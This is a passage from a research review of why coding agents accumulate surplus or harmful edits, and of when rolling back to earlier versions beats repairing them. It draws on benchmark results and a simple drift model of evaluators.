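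Goel and colleagues also checked what would have happened if agents had stopped as soon as their own tests passed. Among the runs that continued past that point, the patches contained 7,269 code blocks when the tests first passed and 7,419 at the end. Stopping there would have raised the average share of needed code only from 70% to 71%. Returning these agents to the first version that passed would have removed very little unneeded code, because most of it was already in that version.

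These results are evidence against the idea that successful patches are full of abandoned experiments. They are weaker evidence about repairs that pile up on one another, for two reasons. The study covers only successful runs, so it leaves out any in which one bad repair led to another until the task failed. Removing one block at a time can also miss a pair of edits that cancel out. In the patched billing function described earlier, removing only the mistaken division or only the multiplication that compensates for it would make the test fail. If the two lines were in separate blocks, the method would classify both as needed, although a programmer who also corrected the delivery fee could delete both.

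Goel and colleagues had planned a much more direct test of the undo conjecture. Their instruction told the agent to use commands for saving and restoring named checkpoints to revert any edit made to test a guess that turned out to be wrong. Before running the main experiments, they decided that the instruction, combined with a final review of the patch, would count as successful if it cut unneeded edits by at least 20% and kept the success rate within one percentage point.

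An experiment giving agents a way to restore earlier versions of their code was never run, because debugging steps had left so little code to remove. This was a good reason to expect little change in patch size. But the experiment could also have shown whether agents would use the option, and whether starting again from a clean version helped them solve more tasks.

Instead, they showed models the finished patches and asked them to justify every change and drop the rest. Most models reviewed their own patches. By the second standard in the table, 65.7% of the code blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but the models removed only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks. The models could therefore recognize and remove some surplus code when asked, although they had left it in the patches they submitted.

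### Asking for a smaller edit

Models also write more than necessary when they get only one attempt and have no earlier mistakes of their own to repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) introduced one or two small errors into each of 400 short, working Python functions, so the smallest repair was known in advance. In half of the tasks, that repair changed a single token, such as a number or an operator.

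In one task, changing one line fixed the function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing data. Both versions passed the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues measured surplus editing as a distance between programs. The distance d is the number of tokens that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into another, divided by the length of the longer version. For a broken function C, its smallest repair G and the model's repair M:

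```
excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

A score of zero means the model changed no more than necessary. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average was 0.195. The researchers then added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average fell by a third, to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired correctly rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. GPT-5.5's score at high reasoning effort nearly halved, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's changed little because it was already low.

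Stricter instructions had a larger effect on Qwen3-14B, the only model the researchers tried them on. Its score fell from 0.123 with the plain request to 0.074 with the added clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three lines. The model repaired about as many functions in every case.

A high score could also come from a sound repair that took a different approach. To check, a person reviewed 100 working repairs with high scores. Of these, 79 had unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives, and 4 were unclear.

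Surplus editing includes more than avoiding deletion. Among the working repairs with the highest scores, 64% added general checks or fallbacks, much as a Guard-and-Go patch does. But 63% rewrote how the function processed its data, which usually means deleting code that worked. In these cases, the models were asked to fix one error but tried to improve the whole function.

Asking a model to preserve the original code might therefore make it even less likely to delete anything. The request suits a function that needs one new number, but a model that followed it too literally might keep the line that displays Van Gogh's name incorrectly. The 400 tasks can't show whether this happens, because hardly any of them required a substantial deletion.

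Training can make the preference for small edits more durable. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for repairs that worked and were close in size to the smallest one. In a version with one error per function, the model's excess score fell from 0.089 to 0.024, and it still repaired about 75% of the functions. When it was trained to copy the smallest repairs directly, it repaired only 39%. Like the deletion pilot, this suggests that models' editing habits depend partly on what their training rewards.

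### What an undo command could not fix

The models in all of these experiments had the tools to remove the code. An agent working on a SWE-bench task can delete any line in the project, and a model that returns a complete file can leave the line out. The models often kept the code anyway, either because they failed to identify deletion as an option or because they put the end of the deletion in the wrong place.

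An undo command would not have helped with the old code in the SWE-bench tasks. Undo can only restore a state from earlier in the run, and the obsolete line was in the project from the start (s_0), so every checkpoint would have contained it until the agent deleted it.

Undo could remove surplus code that the agent itself had written. But the agent added most of that code in the same steps that produced the solution, so returning to a checkpoint from before such a step could discard the solution too. Deleting the unneeded lines would usually be better.

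Undoing a mistake is easier to justify when the agent has not yet built anything on it. If the agent in the billing example had undone its change as soon as it divided the prices by 100, it would never have changed the delivery fee to match.

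## How an early mistake affects later steps

In the billing function, one wrong line led the agent to write a second one. The more often this happens in longer runs, the more an agent could gain by rolling back early.

A common calculation makes long tasks look hopeless for any agent that is sometimes wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the length H of a task that an agent completes with probability s:

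```
p^H = s,   so   H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has about the same chance of completing 693.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, accuracy never changes and the agent never fixes its errors. Sinha and colleagues used these assumptions only for illustration, and real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent introduces an error in 1% of steps but has a 20% chance of finding and fixing it at each later step. Its work would be free of errors at step 100 in about 95% of runs.

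If an agent can't repair anything, and its first error raises its error rate from 1% to 5% per step, the average number of errors in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5. But the chance of a flawless run is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. Errors that lead to more errors therefore matter most when work can be partly right or the agent can still repair it, as with most drawings and programs.

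### Errors in the context

Sinha and colleagues, who introduced the term self-conditioning, used a task that needs no planning to measure how a model's own earlier errors affect its later steps. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it gets one word, adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total.

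The main experiment tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

The researchers also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Under this rule, an old mistake lowers later scores only if it makes new mistakes more likely. Accuracy still fell in later turns.

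Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the models from the main experiment did worse than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Making more of the earlier answers wrong lowered accuracy further.

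Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which helps them learn from good examples in a prompt but also makes them more likely to repeat their own mistakes.

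The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which reinforcement learning has trained them to reason before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to their old totals.

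Ignoring old answers works well in this task because every word the model has received is still in the conversation. An agent can't ignore its earlier edits this way, because they have changed the files it is working on. Not all forms of reasoning helped, either. Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to work step by step still made more errors after a faulty history, although the researchers had to write the reasoning in that history themselves, which may have affected the result.

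As another remedy, Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks filled their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers let it see fewer recent turns. However, the model needs only the last answer and the next word to update the running total. A coding agent with such a short memory could lose track of what the user wanted or which repairs had already failed.

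The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figures were 33% for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, and nobody reran these tasks with the mistakes removed from the context.

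### A wrong number that would not go away

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) confirms that a model can carry an error forward, but also shows that this is different from making new errors. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of up to 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one and do a few other simple things, such as adding two numbers and flagging any code it had seen before.

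Partway through each of 20 runs, Serval changed the counter in the model's latest answer, making it 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. It still added one each time, so the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used would have marked every later step as correct, even though every count after the change was wrong. The instructions had told the model to carry the count forward, so it was arguably doing what it was asked.

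When Serval put the last correct count before every new record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval made the counter go wrong by inserting irrelevant text before each record, then gave one reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed, five never recovered and only four recovered and stayed correct until the end. A note that corrects a mistake may therefore not be enough if the mistake stays in the context. Zhuang and colleagues instead tested removing the errors from a working agent's context.

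Serval's results also limit how much of a late decline self-conditioning can explain. In the original experiment, the counter failed in all 20 runs with the irrelevant text and in none without it, even though the text contained none of the model's errors. The model also got worse at recognizing repeated codes late in the ledger, even when it had made no earlier mistakes. On one machine, these errors rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 steps after it. But five errors are very few, and the task had also become harder, because codes repeated from 150 or 300 records earlier could appear only later in the run.

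Serval did not test thinking mode, so the evidence that thinking removes self-conditioning still comes mainly from the running-total task. If the finding holds for agents that edit files, self-conditioning should be a smaller problem for current models, most of which can reason before they act. An early mistake would then affect later steps more through the work itself than through self-conditioning.

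### Errors that change the work

An agent that misreads a booking can read it again, but if it cancels the booking, the next step begins from a different situation. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether actions that change something are more closely linked to failure than actions that only gather information. They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop.

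For each run, researchers counted the agent's state-changing actions and its reading actions, such as searches, and compared both counts with those from a successful reference run. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each extra or missing action reduced the odds of success.

| Model | Airline: change | Airline: read | Shop: change | Shop: read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
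| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

For example, if GPT-5 would otherwise have an 80% chance of completing an airline task, one extra or missing state-changing action would be associated with a drop to about 34%, and one extra or missing search with a drop to about 79%. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

The difference is large, but part of it comes from how the benchmark defines success. τ-bench checks the database at the end of the run, so an unwanted cancellation can cause failure even if the agent does everything else perfectly. The analysis also attributes each failure to the action that did the damage. If an agent misread a booking and then cancelled the wrong flight, the analysis would count the cancellation but might not record the misreading. The results therefore show where failures take effect, but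 not that one wrong change makes the agent's next decisions worse.

Cuadron and colleagues tried to prevent bad actions rather than give agents a way to reverse them. Their system, SABER, asks the user to confirm each state-changing action, reminds the agent of the rules beforehand and trims old material from the context. With SABER, Qwen3's success rate on a corrected version of the airline tasks rose from 58.5% to 78.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the corrected shop tasks fell from 82.3% to 81.0%. Asking for confirmation also lets the simulated user give the agent new information, so the gain doesn't come only from blocking mistakes.

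### Documents that lose their contents

Errors can accumulate in the work even if the agent never sees its earlier conversation. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) started a new session for every edit, so earlier errors could reach the model only through the document, and it had no record of having made them.

Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and accounts. Each editing task comes with a second instruction that reverses it. In one task, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. A new session then merges the files back into one ledger, in date order. If both edits are perfect, the final document matches the original. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score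 but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

Laban and colleagues put each document through ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The 19 models lost about half of the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter.

These losses didn't speed up, though people often describe them as compounding. The last column below shows how much would have remained if every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first.

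| Model | Left after 1 round trip | Left after 10 | Expected after 10 at the first trip's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41.1% |

Overall, the damage built up without making the next edit more harmful. All 19 models finished above the level that a constant rate of loss would predict. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the last. This could be because fragile documents broke early and had little left to lose. Tasks also repeated, since most documents had fewer than ten, and a repeated edit couldn't remove the same detail twice. An average can also hide individual documents that got worse at an increasing rate.

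The experiment also tests how well models undo an edit by hand, since half of the edits were attempts to return to an earlier version. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 3.2% of the content over the first edit and its reversal, while a saved copy would have restored the earlier version perfectly. Saving a copy is therefore better when someone wants the old version back, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem because people usually want to keep the edits they ask for.

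Four of the models lost another 6 points on average when given tools to read and write files and run code. GPT-5.4's final score was 68.3% with the tools, compared with 71.5% without them. Laban and colleagues used a basic harness, so a better one might have produced better results. Python files were an exception to the general decline, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of them through all 20 edits. Coding agents may therefore be much more likely to build badly on existing code than to corrupt it by accident.

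### Programs that grow around early decisions

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to keep extending their own code. It divides 36 programming problems into 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage of a problem, and at each later stage a new session has to add features to the previous session's code. The agent never sees the tests.

In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later the tool has to support other programming languages and search by code structure. If the agent has put Python-specific rules throughout the program, each new language requires a lot of rewriting. The program met all the requirements at the time, so the decision wasn't a mistake when the agent made it.

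Orlanski and colleagues measured structural erosion, which is how much of a program's complexity has accumulated in functions that were already complicated. They calculated it from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and increases with every branch.

```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10
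          ----------------------------------------------
                     mass of all functions
```

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or matched a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a loop that handled seven options in nearly identical ways.

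The programs also became less reliable. As the problems progressed, the share of stages in which agents passed the tests of the main features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem.

Some decline was likely even for agents that wrote excellent code, because later stages require harder features and larger programs are harder to change. The researchers therefore compared the agents with 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion rose in 53% of those projects. It increased by a median of 0.0053 per sampled change, compared with an average of 0.0264 per stage for the agents. Growth alone probably doesn't explain the agents' decline, although a benchmark stage may involve much more work than a typical change to an existing project.

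Better instructions improved the code from the start but didn't stop the decline. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. The prompt lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed all the tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last.

Newer models have made little progress on correctness. In late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of fully correct stages on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%. It had become much better at avoiding repetitive code than at controlling complicated functions. Its verbosity in that run was 0.16, below the GitHub projects' average of 0.19, but its erosion was 0.56, compared with their 0.34.

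The benchmark can't show how much of the failure in later stages comes from earlier code and how much comes from harder features. To find out, researchers would have to give some agents a well-designed program at the start of a late stage and let others continue with their own. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately avoided replacing the agents' code because they wanted early decisions to have consequences.

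### Rewriting what is already there

Agents can make a program harder to maintain without making a mistake that a test would catch. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, studied how often agents reused existing functions. They gave four models 75 five-turn chains of programming tasks in real Python libraries. As in the other two benchmarks, each turn was a new session that started from the work left by the previous turn.

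Agents could solve every later task by using functions they had written earlier. At turn 2, they used 83.9% of the ones the reference solution relied on, but by turn 5 they used only 69.1%. The instructions listed these functions and agents opened almost all of them at every turn, so failure to find them doesn't explain the drop. Agents also read less of the original library, opening 83.6% of its relevant functions at turn 1 but only 35.4% at turn 5.

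The share of task chains in which an agent had duplicated an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first turn to 50.8% after the fifth. This share can only go up, because a chain that contains one duplicate counts from then on. If 13.8% of the chains without a duplicate had acquired one at every turn, the total would have reached 52.4%. The increase is therefore about what one would expect from the first-turn rate and does not indicate a rapid deterioration.

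The fall in reuse is therefore better evidence that agents changed how they work, though it could also be because they had more functions to choose from at turn 5 than at turn 2. Pass rates barely changed, so the extra copies didn't do much immediate harm. They would matter later, if someone fixed a bug in one copy and missed the other.

Ma and colleagues also varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, was told about its earlier work. The model reused 67.8% of its own functions when its instructions included brief descriptions of them and encouragement to use them. With no information about earlier turns, it reused 30.0%. Including the complete source code produced almost the same result, 29.2%, and led to more duplication. Because the model received the descriptions and encouragement together, either could have raised reuse. But showing the model its old code was not enough to make it reuse more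 of it. Similarly, models often leave obsolete lines in place even when they can see and delete them.

### What a fresh start can reveal

None of these experiments let an agent restore an earlier version of its work and continue from there. They also differ in whether the task itself became harder as it went on.

| Study | Did the task become harder? | Closest thing to going back |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | No, but the conversation grew longer | Researchers replaced wrong answers in the context with correct ones |
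| Serval | Partly; the most distant repeats came late | Reminders of the correct count, with the wrong answers still in the context |
| Cuadron and colleagues | The study compared whole runs and didn't measure decline | Confirmation before an action, but no way to reverse it |
| Laban and colleagues | No; a mix of similar edits, some repeated | The model reversed each edit by hand |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Yes, new features at every stage | None |
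| Ma and colleagues | Probably; each turn added requirements and more code to reuse | None; researchers deleted the project's Git history |

Research on debugging comes closer, because the agent can restart the same problem. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) fits an exponential curve to models' success over repeated attempts to fix their code. On this curve, the chance of success falls by the same proportion with each attempt. The paper also examines the effect of a fresh start.

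The decline within a task can happen even if the model isn't getting worse, because the easiest bugs get fixed first. Suppose a model has 100 bugs to fix, and each attempt has a constant 60% chance of fixing an easy one and a constant 10% chance of fixing a hard one. Its success rate will tend to fall as hard bugs make up more of those that remain.

| Attempt | Easy bugs left | Hard bugs left | Share fixed in this attempt |
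|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 35% |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 25% |
| 3 | 8 | 40.5 | 18% |

The success rate falls by about half in three attempts and follows an exponential curve quite closely, although earlier failures don't affect later attempts.

Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by starting over on the same bugs that would otherwise get another round of patching. If the remaining bugs are simply harder, starting over at the third attempt should also fix about 18% of them. A higher success rate would suggest that the failed attempts were hindering later ones.

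Restarting an agent discards both its code and its conversation, so it wouldn't show which of the two was making later steps worse. Researchers would have to reset only one of them to find out.

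## When going back is better than repairing

Even if an agent's mistakes never led to further ones, rollback could help by removing the damage already done. The argument for rollback has four premises.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Some edits make the work worse | There is nothing to undo |
| The agent or its harness can notice the damage | Bad edits stay, and good ones may disappear |
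| Restoring an earlier version costs less than repairing the current one | A repair would fix the mistake and keep the later work |
| The next attempt will differ from the failed one | The agent makes the same mistake again |

Harmful edits were common in at least one study of models rewriting their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. They tested every rewrite on 600 examples that they had not used to choose among the rewrites. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they started from, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

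Going back also discards any good work done since the mistake, such as the last line of the billing function, so the agent tends to lose more the longer it waits. Some changes can't be undone at all. For example, the system built by Zhuang and colleagues can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a network request.

Notes on the failed attempt make the agent less likely to repeat it, but they can also mislead. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* warns that an agent may generalize too far from one local failure and rule out approaches that would have worked.

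### Twenty edits, with and without undo

A simple model shows how much depends on noticing the damage. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each edit adds 1 point to the quality of the work with probability 0.6 and removes 2 points with probability 0.4. Most edits help, but the harmful ones do more damage, so the average change per edit, or drift, is negative:

```
drift = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2
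```

After 20 edits, the work is on average 4 points worse than at the start. If the agent undoes every harmful edit and keeps the rest, the work instead gains an average of 0.6 points per edit, or 12 points in total.

Real evaluators make mistakes. Let q be the share of harmful edits that the evaluator catches, and r the share of good edits that it wrongly undoes. Then:

```
drift = 0.6(1 − r) − 0.8(1 − q)
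```

| Evaluator | q | r | Drift | Average after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so every edit stays | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −4.0 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | +0.60 | +12.0 |
| Catches half the harmful edits and rarely undoes a good one | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.14 | +2.8 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −2.0 |

The work improves on average only if the drift is above zero. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even condition:

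```
q > 0.25 + 0.75r
```

An evaluator that never rejects a good edit has to catch more than a quarter of the harmful ones. If it rejects a fifth of the good edits, it has to catch more than 40%. For edits that add g points with probability p and otherwise remove l points, the condition is:

```
q > 1 − (1 − r) × p·g / ((1 − p)·l)
```

If q and r are equal, the evaluator doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones, and the drift is −0.2(1 − q). This is negative unless the agent undoes every edit, which leaves the work unchanged. Undoing edits at random therefore slows the decline but doesn't reverse it, and the agent could get the same benefit by making fewer edits. If its average edit improved the work, undoing at random would slow the improvement.

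Having undo is better than not having it under a weaker condition, which is only that q > 0.75r. An experiment could therefore find that agents with undo end up with better work than agents without it, even though both groups make the work worse than it was at the start.

In the model, undoing an edit also uses none of the agent's 20 actions. If each undo used one, an agent with a perfect evaluator could make only about 14 edits, and its average gain would fall from 12 points to about 8.6. Late detection reduces the gain further, because going back also removes the good edits made since. Suppose an edit loses 2 points, and the agent notices only after making four others that gained an average of 0.6 points each. Going back would recover the 2 points but lose 2.4.

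The +12 also depends on each edit being independent of earlier ones. If the agent repeated a failed edit half the time after undoing it, its average gain would settle at about 0.43 points per edit, even with a perfect evaluator. If it repeated the edit nine times in ten, the gain would be about 0.13. If it always repeated the edit, it would make no progress after its first failure.

### Why saving the best version is not enough

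Keep-best selection needs no undo tool, and the agent doesn't have to know about it. IBM Think reports that all eight pencil copies ended below their mid-run peaks, so keep-best selection would have raised every copy's final score. But the agent still continues from its latest version, even if that version is badly damaged.

In the model, if the agent never undoes anything and a perfect evaluator picks the best of its 21 versions, including the original, the result is on average 2.9 points above the start. That is much better than losing 4 points, but far less than the 12 points that perfect rollback would gain. Further editing adds little, because quality usually falls from its peak and doesn't recover. Even in an endless run, the best version would average only about 4.6 points above the start.

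In the model, rollback has no such ceiling because each new edit starts from sound work. With the evaluator that catches half the harmful edits and undoes a tenth of the good ones, the agent gains 2.8 points in 20 edits, about as much as with perfect selection. After 100 edits, it would have gained 14 points. Real work runs out of easy improvements, so the advantage wouldn't grow forever, but an agent that rolls back would still start each edit from better work than one that repairs.

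Picking the best attempt at the end, without rollback, loses much less when each attempt starts from scratch, as with the agents that devised training data for another model. When every edit changes the same drawing or program, a harness can roll back during the run and also submit the best saved version at the end, in case the evaluator accepted a harmful edit.

### A loop that discards every failure

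Some harnesses combine editing, testing and rollback in a fixed routine. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small example in which a coding agent tries to improve the program that trains a language model. The agent changes one file, trains the model for five minutes and checks the result. It keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

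The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, and lower is better. The test code is in a separate file that the agent must not edit. Training time is fixed, so different changes can be compared on the same machine.

A version of *autoresearch* adapted for Apple computers includes the agent's full instructions. The agent commits each change to Git before testing it, then builds on the change if it succeeds or runs `git reset` to undo it if it fails. The agent also records every result in a table that it leaves out of Git. Resetting the code therefore doesn't erase the record of what failed, which gives the agent some protection against repeating those failures.

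The instructions also favor deletion. The agent should keep a change that leaves the score about the same but makes the code much simpler. It should probably reject a tiny improvement that adds 20 lines of awkward code. A rule based on the score alone would give an agent no reason to remove code that did no measurable harm.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the 20 changes made training a larger model 11% faster. An agent without an undo tool would have had to remove the unsuccessful changes by hand or continue with them in place.

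The same rule can work for other kinds of software. With Autoloop, a tool from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, the user names the files an agent may change and a command that produces a number. Autoloop keeps a change only if the number improves.

### When the score is partly luck

A loop that keeps every change that improves the score will also keep some that were merely lucky. If all 700 of Karpathy's experiments had made no real difference and their scores had varied only by chance, about six would still have beaten every earlier score. His agent found 20 improvements, and together they worked on a larger model that wasn't used to choose them, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But that test doesn't show that each of the 20 helped.

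Noise makes an evaluator more likely to accept harmful edits and reject helpful ones. In the drift model, suppose the harness measures each edit with a random error that follows a bell curve, and undoes every edit that doesn't show a gain. The table shows how q, r and the drift depend on the standard deviation of that error.

| Standard deviation of the error | q | r | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.84 | 0.31 | +0.29 |
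| 5 points | 0.66 | 0.42 | +0.07 |
| 10 points | 0.58 | 0.46 | −0.01 |

The rule improves the work on average even when the noise is typically larger than the effect of any edit. Small tests can still be too noisy for it, though. The variation that Hu and Tang measured implies a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points when a harness compares two instructions on 16 examples, and about 1 to 3 points on 256 examples.

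Noise also makes the accepted changes look better than they are. Suppose an edit makes the work 1 point worse and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The edit will appear to help about 16% of the time, and when it does, the average measured gain will be about half a point. If all the proposed edits were like this and each comparison used fresh examples, the work would get steadily worse while every accepted edit was logged as an improvement.

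Most loops reuse the same examples to compare versions. If a version wins partly by luck on those examples, later versions have to beat its inflated score. This can keep out harmful changes, but it can also keep out real improvements. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect, though they couldn't establish how much harm it did. In their main experiment, the final score on the reused examples exceeded accuracy on new ones by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

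Researchers disagree about how much these lucky changes harm the work itself. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) tested small models that revised their own prompts and kept any revision that scored better on 40 reused problems. When no real improvement was available, the models accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of problems, 72% to 100% of those changes were useless or harmful, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

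Shawn's alternative requires stronger evidence. It counts only problems that exactly one version solves. A new version starts with a balance of 1, which grows by half each time it alone is right and halves each time the old version alone is right. The harness accepts the new version if the balance reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A version that is no better has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. With this rule, the models accepted almost no new versions when there was nothing to gain.

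When Shawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, the stricter rule found it every time. When the improvement was smaller, the stricter rule gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18. A stricter evaluator accepts fewer edits that score well by luck, but it also rejects more good ones.

Hu and Tang saw a similar loss of quality in their early runs, but it didn't recur in a larger study whose design they had fixed in advance. In that study, two cautious rules did no better over whole runs than keeping every apparent improvement. Noise therefore makes the reported gains unreliable, but it doesn't always make the work worse. They recommend measuring the real gain by scoring the first and last versions on examples the loop never used. With 64 such examples, the estimate is right on average but typically off by about 6 points.

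A harness can also run extra tests only on doubtful cases. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of research agents builds on one shared best version, so a false improvement affects every later comparison. The harness estimates how much the score varies between two runs of the same program. It accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately. If the gain is smaller, it repeats the test with a new random seed and accepts the change only if both runs beat the current best.

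Repeating a test helps only if the score measures what matters. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes runs in which the scores of nearly every serious candidate differed from the baseline by no more than noise. It took a separate audit to find the candidates that improved results in one region but worsened them in another.

### Changes that get worse before they get better

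Undoing every setback can prevent an agent from improving its code, even with a perfect score. To tidy the patched billing function, a programmer would remove the two lines that cancel each other out and restore the delivery fee to $5. Each change alone gives the wrong amount. A harness that tested after every line would undo whichever change the agent tried first, so the agent would never reach the cleaner version.

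The function is at a local optimum: every small change makes it worse, although a better version exists further away. Testing the whole cleanup as one change would solve this, but it would also require a rule that favors simpler code, because the clean version passes the same test as the old one and so scores no higher. *autoresearch* tests a complete idea at a time, which helps for the same reason, but some ideas need several experiments before they improve the result.

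*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) may describe the same problem over a much longer run. An agent spent about ten weeks and 100 experiments designing a neural network for recognizing images. The harness kept each change that improved on the current best design and reverted the rest. One early change produced about 80% of the total gain on one of the benchmarks, and the dozens of experiments that followed almost never helped.

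Under the rule, the agent couldn't return to an older design and develop it differently, or combine two ideas that had each failed alone. The agent sometimes wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rule, but they also noticed that the agent stayed cautious after a bold idea failed, even when the instructions allowed another. The long plateau ended when they let the agent read research papers and change more of the code. They had only one run and made several changes at once, so they couldn't separate these causes.

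A controlled comparison gives the objection some support. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, using the same model and 100 experiments per run. One agent used the autoresearch rule. Another, The AI Scientist v2, used a tree search, which can return to earlier versions and develop them in different directions. For every agent, the harness submitted the version with the best validation score, so all six had keep-best selection. The agents differed in how they chose the next experiment, including which version to build on.

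On average, the simple rule did almost exactly as well as the tree search. Their gains on new test data were 0.192 and 0.193, measured as a share of each task's full scoring range. But the results differed greatly between tasks. On one image-learning task, the simple rule gained 0.003 and the tree search 0.113. Zou and colleagues found that the simple rule ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, and sixth on tasks where they rarely did.

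The researchers then built an agent that started with the simple rule and, once it stopped improving, developed several of its best versions in parallel. It gained 0.208 on average. This is consistent with the simple rule getting stuck at local optima, but the evidence is preliminary because the agent's lead was small and the researchers tested it on the same 18 tasks whose results they had seen before designing it.

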